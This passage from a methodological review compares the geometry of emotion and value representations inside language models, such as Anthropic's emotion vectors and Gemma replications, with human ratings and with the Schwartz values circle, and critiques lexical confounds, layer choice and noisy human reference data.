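where d is a distance on the map, d̂ is the distance that the data call for, and 0 is a perfect fit. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports a stress of 0.056 and the expected circle for survey data from 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the United Kingdom. Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. The results "largely" supported the predicted order.

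Low stress shows only that a two-dimensional map fits the data, and a map of ten values has 20 coordinates to fit 45 distances. The order of the values around the circle is stronger evidence. Ten values can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, ignoring rotations and mirror images, so even roughly the right order would be very unlikely by chance.

Some values do not appear where expected. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, conformity and tradition did not form separate regions. In *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors*, hedonism was away from achievement, between the values of openness to change and those of concern for others. Both maps included items from other questionnaires, which may have shifted the values. Researchers also have some freedom in reading such maps. The career study drew its regions "subjectively", and the other study allowed the borders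 between values to bend once.

### Why a diagram is a weaker test than data

To compare a model with the circle, researchers have to turn the circle into numbers. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, space the 19 values evenly, so two values k steps apart have a distance of 2k/19. The 171 pairs then have only nine different distances. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* points out that the theory describes a continuum, which researchers can divide into any number of values, so the even spacing is a convenience. Yeste and Rosso use the circle as a soft guide for detecting values in text, because a text can express tension or compromise between opposing values.

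A crude model can score well against such a regular target. For example, a model might only separate the ten original values into two groups, the five about personal goals (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power) and the other five. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, the model's distances correlate at 0.53 with the number of steps between them, even though the model has no circle and makes no distinctions within either group.

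A diagram also has no noise ceiling, because it contains no individual responses whose disagreement could be measured. It therefore can't show whether 0.53 is a poor score or close to what human data would get. Researchers could find out by scoring people's own data against the same diagram, but it would be better to compare the model with those data directly. If people barely separate conformity from tradition, a model that separates them clearly will score higher against the diagram even though it matches people less well.

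## Emotion geometry inside language models

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the model's emotion vectors with people's ratings of valence and arousal. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison on models that anyone can download, and one researcher measured how much of the match comes from the texts' wording alone.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. In each story a character feels the emotion, but the model was told not to name it. Every emotion appears with every topic, so differences in topic can't explain differences between emotions. Other details can still vary with the emotion. For example, a job interview might end with an offer in a story about pride and with a panic attack in one about terror.

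The researchers averaged the model's activity over each story from the 50th token on, since the emotion should be clear by then. They averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and centred the resulting vectors.

They then tried to remove whatever had nothing to do with emotion. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that together explained half of its variance, and subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto them:

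v = u − Σ (u · pₖ) pₖ

Here u is the emotion vector before this step, and each pₖ is a neutral component of length 1. For example, if stories about nostalgia had longer sentences, and sentence length also varied a lot in the neutral transcripts, this step would remove the influence of sentence length. A feature that seldom varies in neutral text, such as whether someone is crying, would stay in the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors probably still reflect some confounds in the stories.

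At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26 per cent of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a 1977 study by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with the valence ratings, and positions on the second at 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

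This comparison uses positions along two axes, whereas RSA uses the distances between all pairs. It covers only part of the geometry. Squaring 0.81 gives 0.66, so valence ratings account for about two thirds of the variation along one axis. That axis holds 26 per cent of the total variation, so the valence match covers about 17 per cent of the total. The same calculation for arousal gives 7 per cent. If the 45 rated emotions are typical, the two matches together cover about a quarter of the variation among the vectors. Much of the difference between guilt and grief, which are both unpleasant, may lie in the rest, for which the study has no human comparison data.

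Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the result. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, might show similar structure if applied to the stories or even the emotion words. They treated the geometry as a "sanity check" on their vectors.

### Replications on Google's Gemma models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The base version was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

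The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels gave a correlation as high on either axis. Resampling the 45 rated emotions gave 95 per cent intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Anthropic's figures for Claude fall inside both intervals, so 45 emotions are too few to tell whether Claude matches people better than Gemma does.

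A larger study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), followed in October. It covers three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow instructions). Valence correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 and arousal correlations from 0.36 to 0.67. The matrices of similarities among the 171 emotions were almost the same in all six models, with scores above 0.99 in all nine comparisons. But the models share a tokenizer and training data and were given the same stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement among unrelated models would be.

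### What the words of the stories already provide

As a lexical baseline, Hollowell averaged each model's static token vectors within each story and built emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way. The baseline leaves out word order and the model's own processing. The table compares the baseline's correlations with those at the layer two thirds of the way through each model.

| Gemma 2 model | Valence, static vectors | Valence, two-thirds layer | Arousal, static vectors | Arousal, two-thirds layer |
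|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.485 | 0.711 | 0.125 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 0.485 | 0.764 | 0.128 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 0.507 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 0.500 | 0.777 | 0.174 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 0.479 | 0.720 | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 0.479 | 0.772 | 0.178 | 0.578 |

The static vectors already reach about 0.5 for valence. For arousal they stay below 0.2, which is not significant in any of the models. Hollowell found the same pattern with two other sets of human ratings, which cover up to 161 of the emotions.

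The baseline itself depends on removing the neutral components. Without that step, the valence correlation of the static vectors is between 0.03 and 0.07 in the four smaller models and 0.38 in the two largest, probably because general properties of the tokens, such as how common they are, dominate the first axis.

Much of the finer arrangement is also present in the static vectors, before any processing. In the 27B base model, Hollowell compared the similarities among all 171 emotions in these vectors with those at layer 31, two thirds of the way through. The two sets of similarities had a match score of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 in the static vectors and 0.987 at layer 31. The first 22 layers hardly changed the overall arrangement, and most of the remaining change came in the next five.

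To test whether two models arrange the emotions alike, Hollowell fitted a map from one model's vectors to the other's, allowing only a rotation or reflection and one change of scale. Hollowell fitted the map on four fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict where each remaining emotion should lie in the second model. A prediction was correct if the nearest of the 171 vectors belonged to the right emotion, so a random guess would be right once in 171 tries. Across 15 pairs of models, the maps missed only one emotion in total. After Hollowell removed the two main axes, 96.5 per cent of predictions were still correct for the smallest and largest base models, so these models share far more structure than valence and arousal.

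Both models in each pair processed the same stories. When one model's vectors came from 50 of the topics and the other's came from the remaining 50, accuracy was 87 to 92 per cent. Hollowell then counted the words in each emotion's stories, without using the models. Word counts from one half of the topics identified the emotions in the other half 87.7 or 88.3 per cent of the time, depending on the direction, and removing the emotion names made no difference. The word counts had an advantage, because both halves use the same vocabulary and the comparison needed no fitted map. But comparing a single model with itself across the two halves also needs no map, and accuracy there was 88 to 92 per cent.

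The shared arrangement of emotions in different models doesn't clearly exceed what word choice can produce, and neither does the pattern of which emotions are closest neighbours. But the valence axis exceeds this lexical baseline by 0.21 to 0.29, and the arousal axis by 0.24 to 0.49.

It's less clear how the layers produce those gains. The baseline takes valence only from the first component of the static vectors and arousal only from the second, so it would miss information in other components. According to Hollowell, earlier researchers could recover people's emotional ratings from static word vectors by fitting a predictor, although only valence appeared among the leading components. The layers may therefore make valence and arousal more prominent without adding much information about either. A fairer comparison would fit a predictor to each kind of vector and test it on emotions left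 out of the fit.

The strongest evidence against a purely lexical explanation comes from when the vectors are active rather than how they are arranged. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages that differed only in a number, such as a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. When the user reported feeling great after taking it, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. In another test, early layers responded to an emotion word in much the same way whether or not the user reported feeling that emotion, while later layers responded only when the user did. Word counts could hardly distinguish such messages. However, a model could pass both tests even if its vectors were arranged quite differently from people's emotions.

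### An arousal axis that moves

The large gain for arousal is also the least stable of these results. Hollowell analysed layer 17 of the smallest Gemma 2 model because it is about two thirds of the way through the model's 26 layers. The base model's arousal correlation is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18.

Measuring the smallest base model at layer 18 instead of layer 17 nearly removes an apparent effect of model size. With layer 17, the arousal correlation rises by 0.168 from the smallest base model to the largest, and a test that resampled the 45 emotions gave a p-value of about 0.00001. With layer 18, the rise is 0.012 and the p-value is 0.50. The test accounted for the choice of emotions but not the choice of layer.

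The choice of component matters even more. In the 27B base model, the second component has 13.4 per cent of the variance and the third has 11.6 per cent. When two components have nearly equal variance, small changes in the data can rotate them, and arousal then moves from one to the other. If the two components are uncorrelated across the rated emotions, then

R² = r₂² + r₃²

where r₂ and r₃ are their correlations with arousal and R is the correlation of the best combination of the two. Hollowell found an R of 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.75 at layer 31, so the amount of arousal information hardly changed. But the second component's own correlation went from −0.41 to 0.67. At layer 38 it reached 0.74, so a researcher who was free to pick the layer could report almost any value for this model.

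The choice of emotions has a similar effect. When Hollowell computed the components from random lists of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the second component's median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. In the October study, using only the 45 rated emotions moved arousal to the third component in all six models. Hollowell therefore does not count the arousal axis as replicated in the 27B model, even though its correlation of 0.67 is almost the same as Claude's 0.66.

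How closely the first component tracks valence can also vary from layer to layer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) measured every layer of two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 about 63 per cent of the way through. In Gemma 4 E4B, on one set of stories, the correlation was high in the early layers, fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered to only about 0.2 at the end. A researcher who followed the two-thirds rule would probably have found almost no valence axis there. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two layers, so valence had probably moved off the first component without disappearing from the model.

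### What model-written stories contribute

A story about fury written by a language model reflects that model's concept of fury. If a second model reads the story, the second model's emotion vectors may partly reflect how the first distinguishes emotions. Claude wrote the stories in both of Hollowell's studies, so those studies can't separate how the reading model distinguishes emotions from how Claude does.

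Van der Ben and colleagues could separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the model reading them, because each of their two models wrote a set of stories and read both sets. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer for each model with each set of stories.

| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
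| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Which model wrote the stories makes little difference for valence. For arousal, both models score roughly two to three times as high when reading Gemma's stories as when reading Apertus's. Apertus does worse on its own stories, so the gap is not simply due to each model understanding its own stories best. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily signs of arousal, but they did not check this.

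The two low scores for arousal, 0.17 and 0.21, may not reflect any match. Suppose that human ratings are available for about 160 of the emotions and that a model has 40 independent layers. If the second component were unrelated to arousal in every layer, the largest of the 40 correlations, ignoring sign, would still typically be about 0.19. Real layers resemble one another, so the correlation expected by chance would be lower, but picking the best layer could still account for much of both scores.

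The arousal axis therefore depends partly on the stories. Claude's stories may contain clearer signs of arousal than Apertus's, which would help explain the higher correlations in the Gemma 2 models. However, van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the studies by Anthropic and Hollowell, so small samples may have lowered all their arousal scores.

Hollowell also looked for the geometry in documents from public collections, which the study had not generated. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' readings across 831,703 tokens. The resulting matrix correlated at 0.907 with the matrix of cosines between the vectors.

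This result is less informative than it looks, because similar vectors give similar readings on almost any text. If a and b are two emotion vectors and C is the covariance matrix of the model's activity, which records how its units vary together, then

correlation of readings = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb)

If the activity varied equally in all directions, C would cancel out and the correlation would equal the cosine exactly, whatever the documents were about. Real activity varies unevenly, so the arithmetic does not guarantee the 0.907, but it could account for much of it.

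The evidence from individual tokens is more mixed. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53 per cent), the token with the strongest response in the whole collection was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66 per cent of the time, so the vectors respond to content more than chance would predict. Hollowell also found that the vectors tend to be active across whole emotional passages, even where the strongest token is unrelated to the emotion.

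Hollowell's October study describes a comparison by Reichman, Avsian and Heck, who took emotion directions from synthetic sentences and tested whether the emotions had the same relative positions in human-written text from eight datasets. Instruction-tuned models reproduced the synthetic positions more closely than base models did, but distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more. Synthetic and human text can therefore match broadly even when the distances between neighbouring emotions are wrong.

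### Studies without generated stories

Three other studies use human-written texts or single words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both use GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments that human readers labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses English and Chinese words. The table compares them with the study that exchanged stories between models.

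| Study | Texts | Emotions | Human ratings | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | model-written stories | 171 | emotion words | a second set of stories |
| Choi and Weber | Reddit comments | 16 to 20 | 17 emotion words | shuffled labels |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | 27 | 44,728 words | words outside the fit |
| Wu and colleagues | single words | 26 | words in two languages | two languages, two models |

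None of these checks rules out word choice as an explanation. For example, a grateful comment is likely to contain "thanks" whether a person or a model wrote it.

Choi and Weber asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in each comment. They kept only the comments that each model labelled correctly, 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. This filter probably favours comments with explicit emotional language. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the model's activity and used its accuracy as the distance, so emotions that are easy to tell apart count as far apart. They then used these distances to place the emotions on a flat map, which they rotated to fit people's valence and arousal ratings.

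The maps fitted the ratings better than maps with shuffled labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. At the 5 per cent level, chance would produce about two such layers in each model. But the test measures both dimensions together, so a map that captured only valence could pass.

The two-dimensional maps also leave out most of the geometry. The effective dimensionality of Gemma's distances was about 17, and the maximum for 20 emotions is 19. Because the variance is spread so evenly, two dimensions can capture only about a fifth of it. The emotions are all nearly the same distance from one another, and the resemblance to the human layout comes from small differences between those distances.

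### A line, a circle or a V

People tend to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions as more arousing than neutral ones, so emotions plotted by valence and arousal form a V with neutral at the bottom. Choi and Weber found a similar shape in both models and tested whether distances along the V describe the emotions better than straight-line distances do.

Choi and Weber used Isomap, which measures the distance between two points along a chain of near neighbours. On a V-shaped curve, the route from sadness to joy goes down one arm and up the other, so Isomap unrolls the V into a line. In one-dimensional maps, Isomap kept neighbours together better than the straight-line method did, with median score gains of 0.161 for Gemma and 0.127 for Mistral. With more dimensions, the difference was below 0.03. The curvature is therefore real but slight, and they describe the space as almost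 Euclidean, meaning that straight-line distances describe it well.

Sun and colleagues report a circle of emotions from the same collection of comments. For Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, they subtracted the average activity on neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. That fits Hollowell's result for random lists of 27 emotions. Combining several components in a regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

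Those higher figures measure the fit to the same 27 emotions used in the regression. In an ordinary regression, ten unrelated components would produce a correlation of about 0.62 with any set of 27 ratings, although the penalised version that Sun and colleagues used overfits less. The researchers also got the ratings by asking the model itself to rate each emotion, but human ratings gave similar or better fits. A more demanding test compared the axes with people's ratings of 44,728 English words, most of which were not used in the fit. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

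The evidence for a circle is weaker than the evidence for a valence axis. Sun and colleagues measured circularity by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would score infinity, and points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8. Their three models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76, so the lowest gives no reason to prefer a ring to a disc. The method also assumes the two axes, since its regression fits directions to valence and arousal.

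### English and Chinese

Wu and colleagues compared English and Chinese emotion words in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 26 emotions, they collected up to ten words that people associate with it in each language, and took every feature that those words activated. In Gemma, this gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. The autoencoder has only about 16,000 features, so each language's "emotion space" contains about half of them and is hardly specific to emotion.

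The researchers then reduced the features of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words to three dimensions. All three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal, in both languages and both models. But the reduction method also used each word's emotion label, so it could place all the joy words together because they shared a label.

This makes the significance levels hard to interpret. If the labels pulled the words into 26 tight clusters at random positions, a dimension would typically correlate with valence at about 0.16 by chance, ignoring the sign. With thousands of words, even a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant in a standard test that treats each word as an independent observation. Shuffling whole emotions instead of words would give a fairer test.

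Wu and colleagues also report that the emotion features predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for large sets of words in both languages. Hollowell built emotion vectors from English stories alone, yet the one for "loving" favours the Portuguese word for "hearts" among the words the model could produce. This is some further evidence that emotion representations cross languages, but other vectors favour foreign words with no clear connection to the emotion.

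Jackson and colleagues found that valence widely shapes emotion meanings, so matching people on valence in two languages is the easier part. A model could match both English and Chinese speakers on valence while using the English arrangement of emotions for Chinese words. To rule that out, researchers would need to find pairs of emotions that the two groups judge differently and check whether the model's distances between those emotions change with the language in the same direction.

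## Emotion concepts compared through people's and models' ratings

Researchers can ask people and models the same questions about emotions and compare the answers, instead of comparing people's ratings with a model's internal activity. This works even when that activity is not public. However, it measures how a model describes emotions when prompted, which may differ from how the model represents them internally.

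Bhattacharyya, Kuriabov and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions*, which they have since revised and retitled *Too Categorical to be Human*. They drew on appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they interpret a situation. These interpretations, called appraisals, include judging that someone else is to blame or that the outcome is uncertain. Losing a job might make one person angry because it seems unfair, and another afraid because the rent is due.

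### Seventeen questions about 270 situations

The revised study uses 270 everyday situations, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions, including pride, shame, boredom and "challenge". GPT-4o wrote most of them, starting from examples in a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, and human raters checked that each situation fitted its emotion. People and models were asked to imagine being in each situation and told which emotion they had felt. They then answered 17 questions on topics including pleasantness, certainty, effort, fairness and who was responsible.

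The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States but kept only 41 after quality checks. Each person rated 30 situations, which left an average of 3.7 raters per situation. Eight models answered every question once.

With so few raters, the human data are noisy. The reliability of the average ratings for a situation was 0.441, so less than half of the variation in those averages reflects differences between situations, and the rest depends on who happened to rate them. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.18, and each situation would need about 42 raters for the average to reach 0.9.

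An emotion's average profile is far more reliable than that of a single situation, because it combines about 18 situations. When the researchers randomly split the participants in half, the two groups' emotion profiles correlated at 0.911. The human data are therefore good enough for comparing typical fear with typical anger, but much weaker for comparing one frightening situation with another.

### Spread within an emotion and distance between emotions

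The 17 ratings of a situation make it a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the situations for one emotion form a cloud of points. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare clouds using the Wasserstein distance. For two clouds of n points each, it pairs every point in one with a point in the other so that the pairs are as close as possible overall:

W(X, Y) = √[ smallest possible value of (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² ]

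Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two points in pair i. The between-emotion distance is the average of W over all 105 pairs of emotions. To get the within-emotion distance, the researchers repeatedly split one emotion's situations into random halves and measured W between the halves. The separation ratio is the between-emotion distance divided by the within-emotion distance.

In this invented example, people and a model rate how responsible someone else was in four anger situations and four fear situations:

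| | Anger | Fear | Between | Within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| Model | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

People's ratings and the model's ratings both average 8 for anger and 4 for fear. But some of the people's anger ratings overlap with their fear ratings, while the model's do not.

### The same broad structure with sharper categories

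People's and models' ratings had much in common in the real data. Pleasantness and enjoyment dominated the first principal component for both. Emotions of opposite valence were farther apart than emotions of the same valence, by a factor of about 1.45 for people and 1.39 to 1.51 for the models.

The models nevertheless separated the emotions more sharply. The last two columns of the table show the ratio under two of the researchers' controls.

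| | Between | Within | Ratio | Ratio with noise added | Ratio without emotion names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – | 1.31 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
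| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 1.87 |

The larger distances between emotions and the smaller spread within them are partly the same finding. The researchers first standardised each question, which fixed its total variation, so less variation within emotions means more between them. The result concerns the proportions of variation within and between emotions, and doesn't show that the models used a narrower range of the scale.

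A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the 17 ratings also did better with the models' ratings than with people's. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.07 for random guessing, was 0.26 for people and 0.63 to 0.80 for the models. It labelled half of the disgust situations as contempt when it used people's ratings, and 17 per cent when it used the models'.

The models also resembled one another. For a given emotion, the average Wasserstein distance was 2.37 between two models' clouds, compared with 4.14 between the clouds of random groups of about five people.

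### Could the method produce the gap?

Averaging several people's ratings reduced the within-emotion distance from 4.36 with one rater per situation to 3.60 with all available raters, so it can't explain why people's emotions look more spread out.

Having few raters is a more serious problem because random error spreads out the human clouds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a straight line to squared distance against 1/k, where k is the number of raters, and estimated that unlimited raters would give a human ratio of 1.39. But the distance falls faster than this line as raters are added. Refitting the line without the single-rater result gives about 1.49, which is still below every model's original ratio.

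The researchers also added random noise to the models' ratings, with a standard deviation of s/√n for each rating, where n is the number of people who gave that rating and s is the spread of their answers. This removed about 60 per cent of the average gap between models and people in the separation ratio. Every model still placed emotions significantly further apart than people did, and all but QwQ 32B had a significantly smaller spread within emotions in every run. The gap in classifier accuracy shrank less, with 73 per cent of it remaining on average. Human measurement error therefore explains much of the difference in spread, but not why the classifier identifies emotions so much better from a model's ratings.

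In personality research, noise in people's answers may explain more of the difference between models and people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that models' questionnaire answers were more internally consistent than people's, with an average reliability of 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people. Random error weakens the correlations in human data, and correcting for it largely removed the models' apparently stronger structure.

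Naming the emotion could also sharpen the categories, if models rate the typical case of "guilt" and pay little attention to the situation. When the models weren't given the name, the average gap between their ratios and people's shrank by more than half, although the people in this comparison had seen the name. The models often described a different emotion from the intended one. Another language model that read only these descriptions matched them to the intended emotion 46 to 57 per cent of the time. In the situations that did match, the models' ratios were still 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people. Removing the name and adding noise each close more than half of the gap, so a test that did both would be stricter than either alone.

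Sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, could matter because each model answered only once. The added noise partly addresses this because it also makes answers more random. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) provides more direct evidence, having run each model 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4o's average ratings of pictures correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but its repeated ratings of a picture varied less than different people's ratings did. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) also found that ratings from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied less than people's, and the models' ratings did not vary most on the items where people disagreed most. Both studies measure disagreement about a single item, whereas the appraisal study measures differences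 between situations.

The finding that models resemble one another is less secure. Adding noise raised the average distance between models from 2.37 to 3.76, closing about four fifths of the gap with the human groups. The human groups had also rated fewer situations, and distances between smaller samples tend to be larger. Matching the number of situations, without adding noise, raised the distance between models to 2.77. In each test, the models remained closer to one another than the human groups were on all 15 emotions, but applying both corrections together might remove most of the difference.

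Other studies disagree on whether models are more similar to each other than to people. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), ratings correlated at 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which gave questionnaires to 37 models, pairs of models were on average about as similar to each other (0.73) as the median model was to people (0.71).

### Personas, points of view and training stages

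Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers would become more varied if they were asked to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan, and found no detectable difference. This is a notable failure if emotion concepts vary between cultures, as the research on emotion words suggests, although the study had human data from only one of the five countries.

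Assigning a model a personality changed its answers considerably. A model told to answer as a highly neurotic person, for example, rated situations as requiring more effort. But in 81 per cent of combinations of model and personality, the answers moved further from people's. The categories stayed sharp when the questions were about another person instead of "you", though some models then rated unpleasant situations as less demanding.

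The researchers also tested whether the sharpness could come from the later stages of training, which can reduce the variety of a model's output. They used six versions of Olmo 3 7B, saved at stages from early training to the finished assistant. The early versions do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers used the rating that each version assigned the highest probability. This also removes the effect of sampling temperature.

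### A new human reference changed the verdict

The first version of the study compared six models with human results published in 1985, and described most of the open models' ratings as less structured than people's. QwQ 32B's ratings, for example, needed seven principal components to account for as much variation as six did in the human data. In the revised version, which uses new human ratings of the same situations, the ratings from all the models, including QwQ 32B, are more compact than people's.

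The conclusion about effort also changed. In the first version, effort mattered far more to most models than to people. In the revised version, effort dominates the second component for people, while responsibility dominates it for the models. Some models and methods changed between versions, so the change in human data may not be the only cause. Even so, a claim that models are too diffuse or too categorical depends heavily on which human data they are compared with.

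### How a broad match can hide a fine mismatch

A matrix of category averages can't show the difference in spread, because averaging the ratings for each emotion removes the information about overlap before anyone computes a correlation. In the invented example, average anger and average fear are 4 apart for both people and the model, so the people's and model's matrices would match perfectly.

Anthropic's emotion vectors have the same limitation. Each is an average over many stories, so they can't show whether Claude's representation of fear varies between situations as much as people's does. To test this, researchers would have to keep a separate vector for each story and compare the spread of those vectors with the spread of the human data.

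Averages can reveal other fine differences, such as which pairs of emotions the models place too far apart. In the appraisal study, the models separated emotions by who was responsible more than people did. Pairs that differed in this way were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as other pairs for the models, while the ratio for people was 1.06, which was not significant. A single correlation over all pairs could easily miss this difference, because valence accounts for so much of the variation.

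*From Stories to Features* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing models with one another. Its matrices cover 1,036 concepts and 536,130 pairs, so a few concepts with the wrong neighbours would hardly affect the overall score. The researchers therefore also compare the models one concept at a time, using each concept's similarities to the other 1,035.

The mismatch also appears outside emotions. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the internal vectors of more than 40 models with human data on 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories. The models broadly reproduced the categories but missed how typical each item was, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording scenarios shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but shifted four older models' ratings by only 0.42 to 1.25.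 Both results fit the idea that models respond more to the general category and less to the particular case than people do.

### Whether a model's concepts stay the same across tasks

In 2023, Suresh and colleagues found that people's concepts had a similar structure across three tasks, but the structure recovered from the models they tested depended on whether the model listed features, rated pairs or chose between words. If a model's arrangement of concepts changes with the task, a match with people on one set of ratings would be weak evidence about its concepts in general.

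Some of this inconsistency may come from the tasks. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, gave eight models two tasks on the same 5,000 nouns. In one, the model picked the two of 16 candidate words most related to a cue. In the other, it freely produced five associated words. The forced choices matched the model's internal geometry much better than the free associations did. The researchers attribute this to the free-association data, in which answers are spread over a vast vocabulary and two cues rarely produce the same words. A model can therefore appear to have different concepts in two tasks because one task measures them poorly.

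Evidence from models' internal representations gives more support to the idea that concepts stay stable across tasks. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that the numbers 1 to 9 kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch was about 0.01, where 0 is a perfect fit. But numbers have an unusually clear order, so emotions may be less stable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a single set of representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict people's similarity judgments, categories and ratings of features such as size. This result is harder to explain if the model arranges concepts separately for each task.

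The vector for an individual concept still changes with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how a word's vector shifts when the prompt mentions, for instance, the feelings the word evokes instead of just naming it. No single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. Nevertheless, the pattern of shifts in one model helped predict those in another.

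In the appraisal study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested consistency directly by asking people and models which of the 17 questions best distinguish two emotions, then comparing the answers with their ratings of individual situations. The two rankings correlated at 0.24 to 0.55 for the models and at 0.06 for people, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers suggest that people may have little insight into how they tell emotions apart, but about five noisy answers per pair may also be too few to detect that insight. If the human result is real, a model's concepts can differ from people's by being more consistent.

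## Value geometry inside language models

Most researchers studying values compare a model's vectors with a diagram, the Schwartz circle, rather than with people's ratings. They test whether the vectors for neighbouring values on the circle are similar and those for opposing values are dissimilar. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Steering Geometry* with seven ways of building the vectors, and the results varied greatly between methods.

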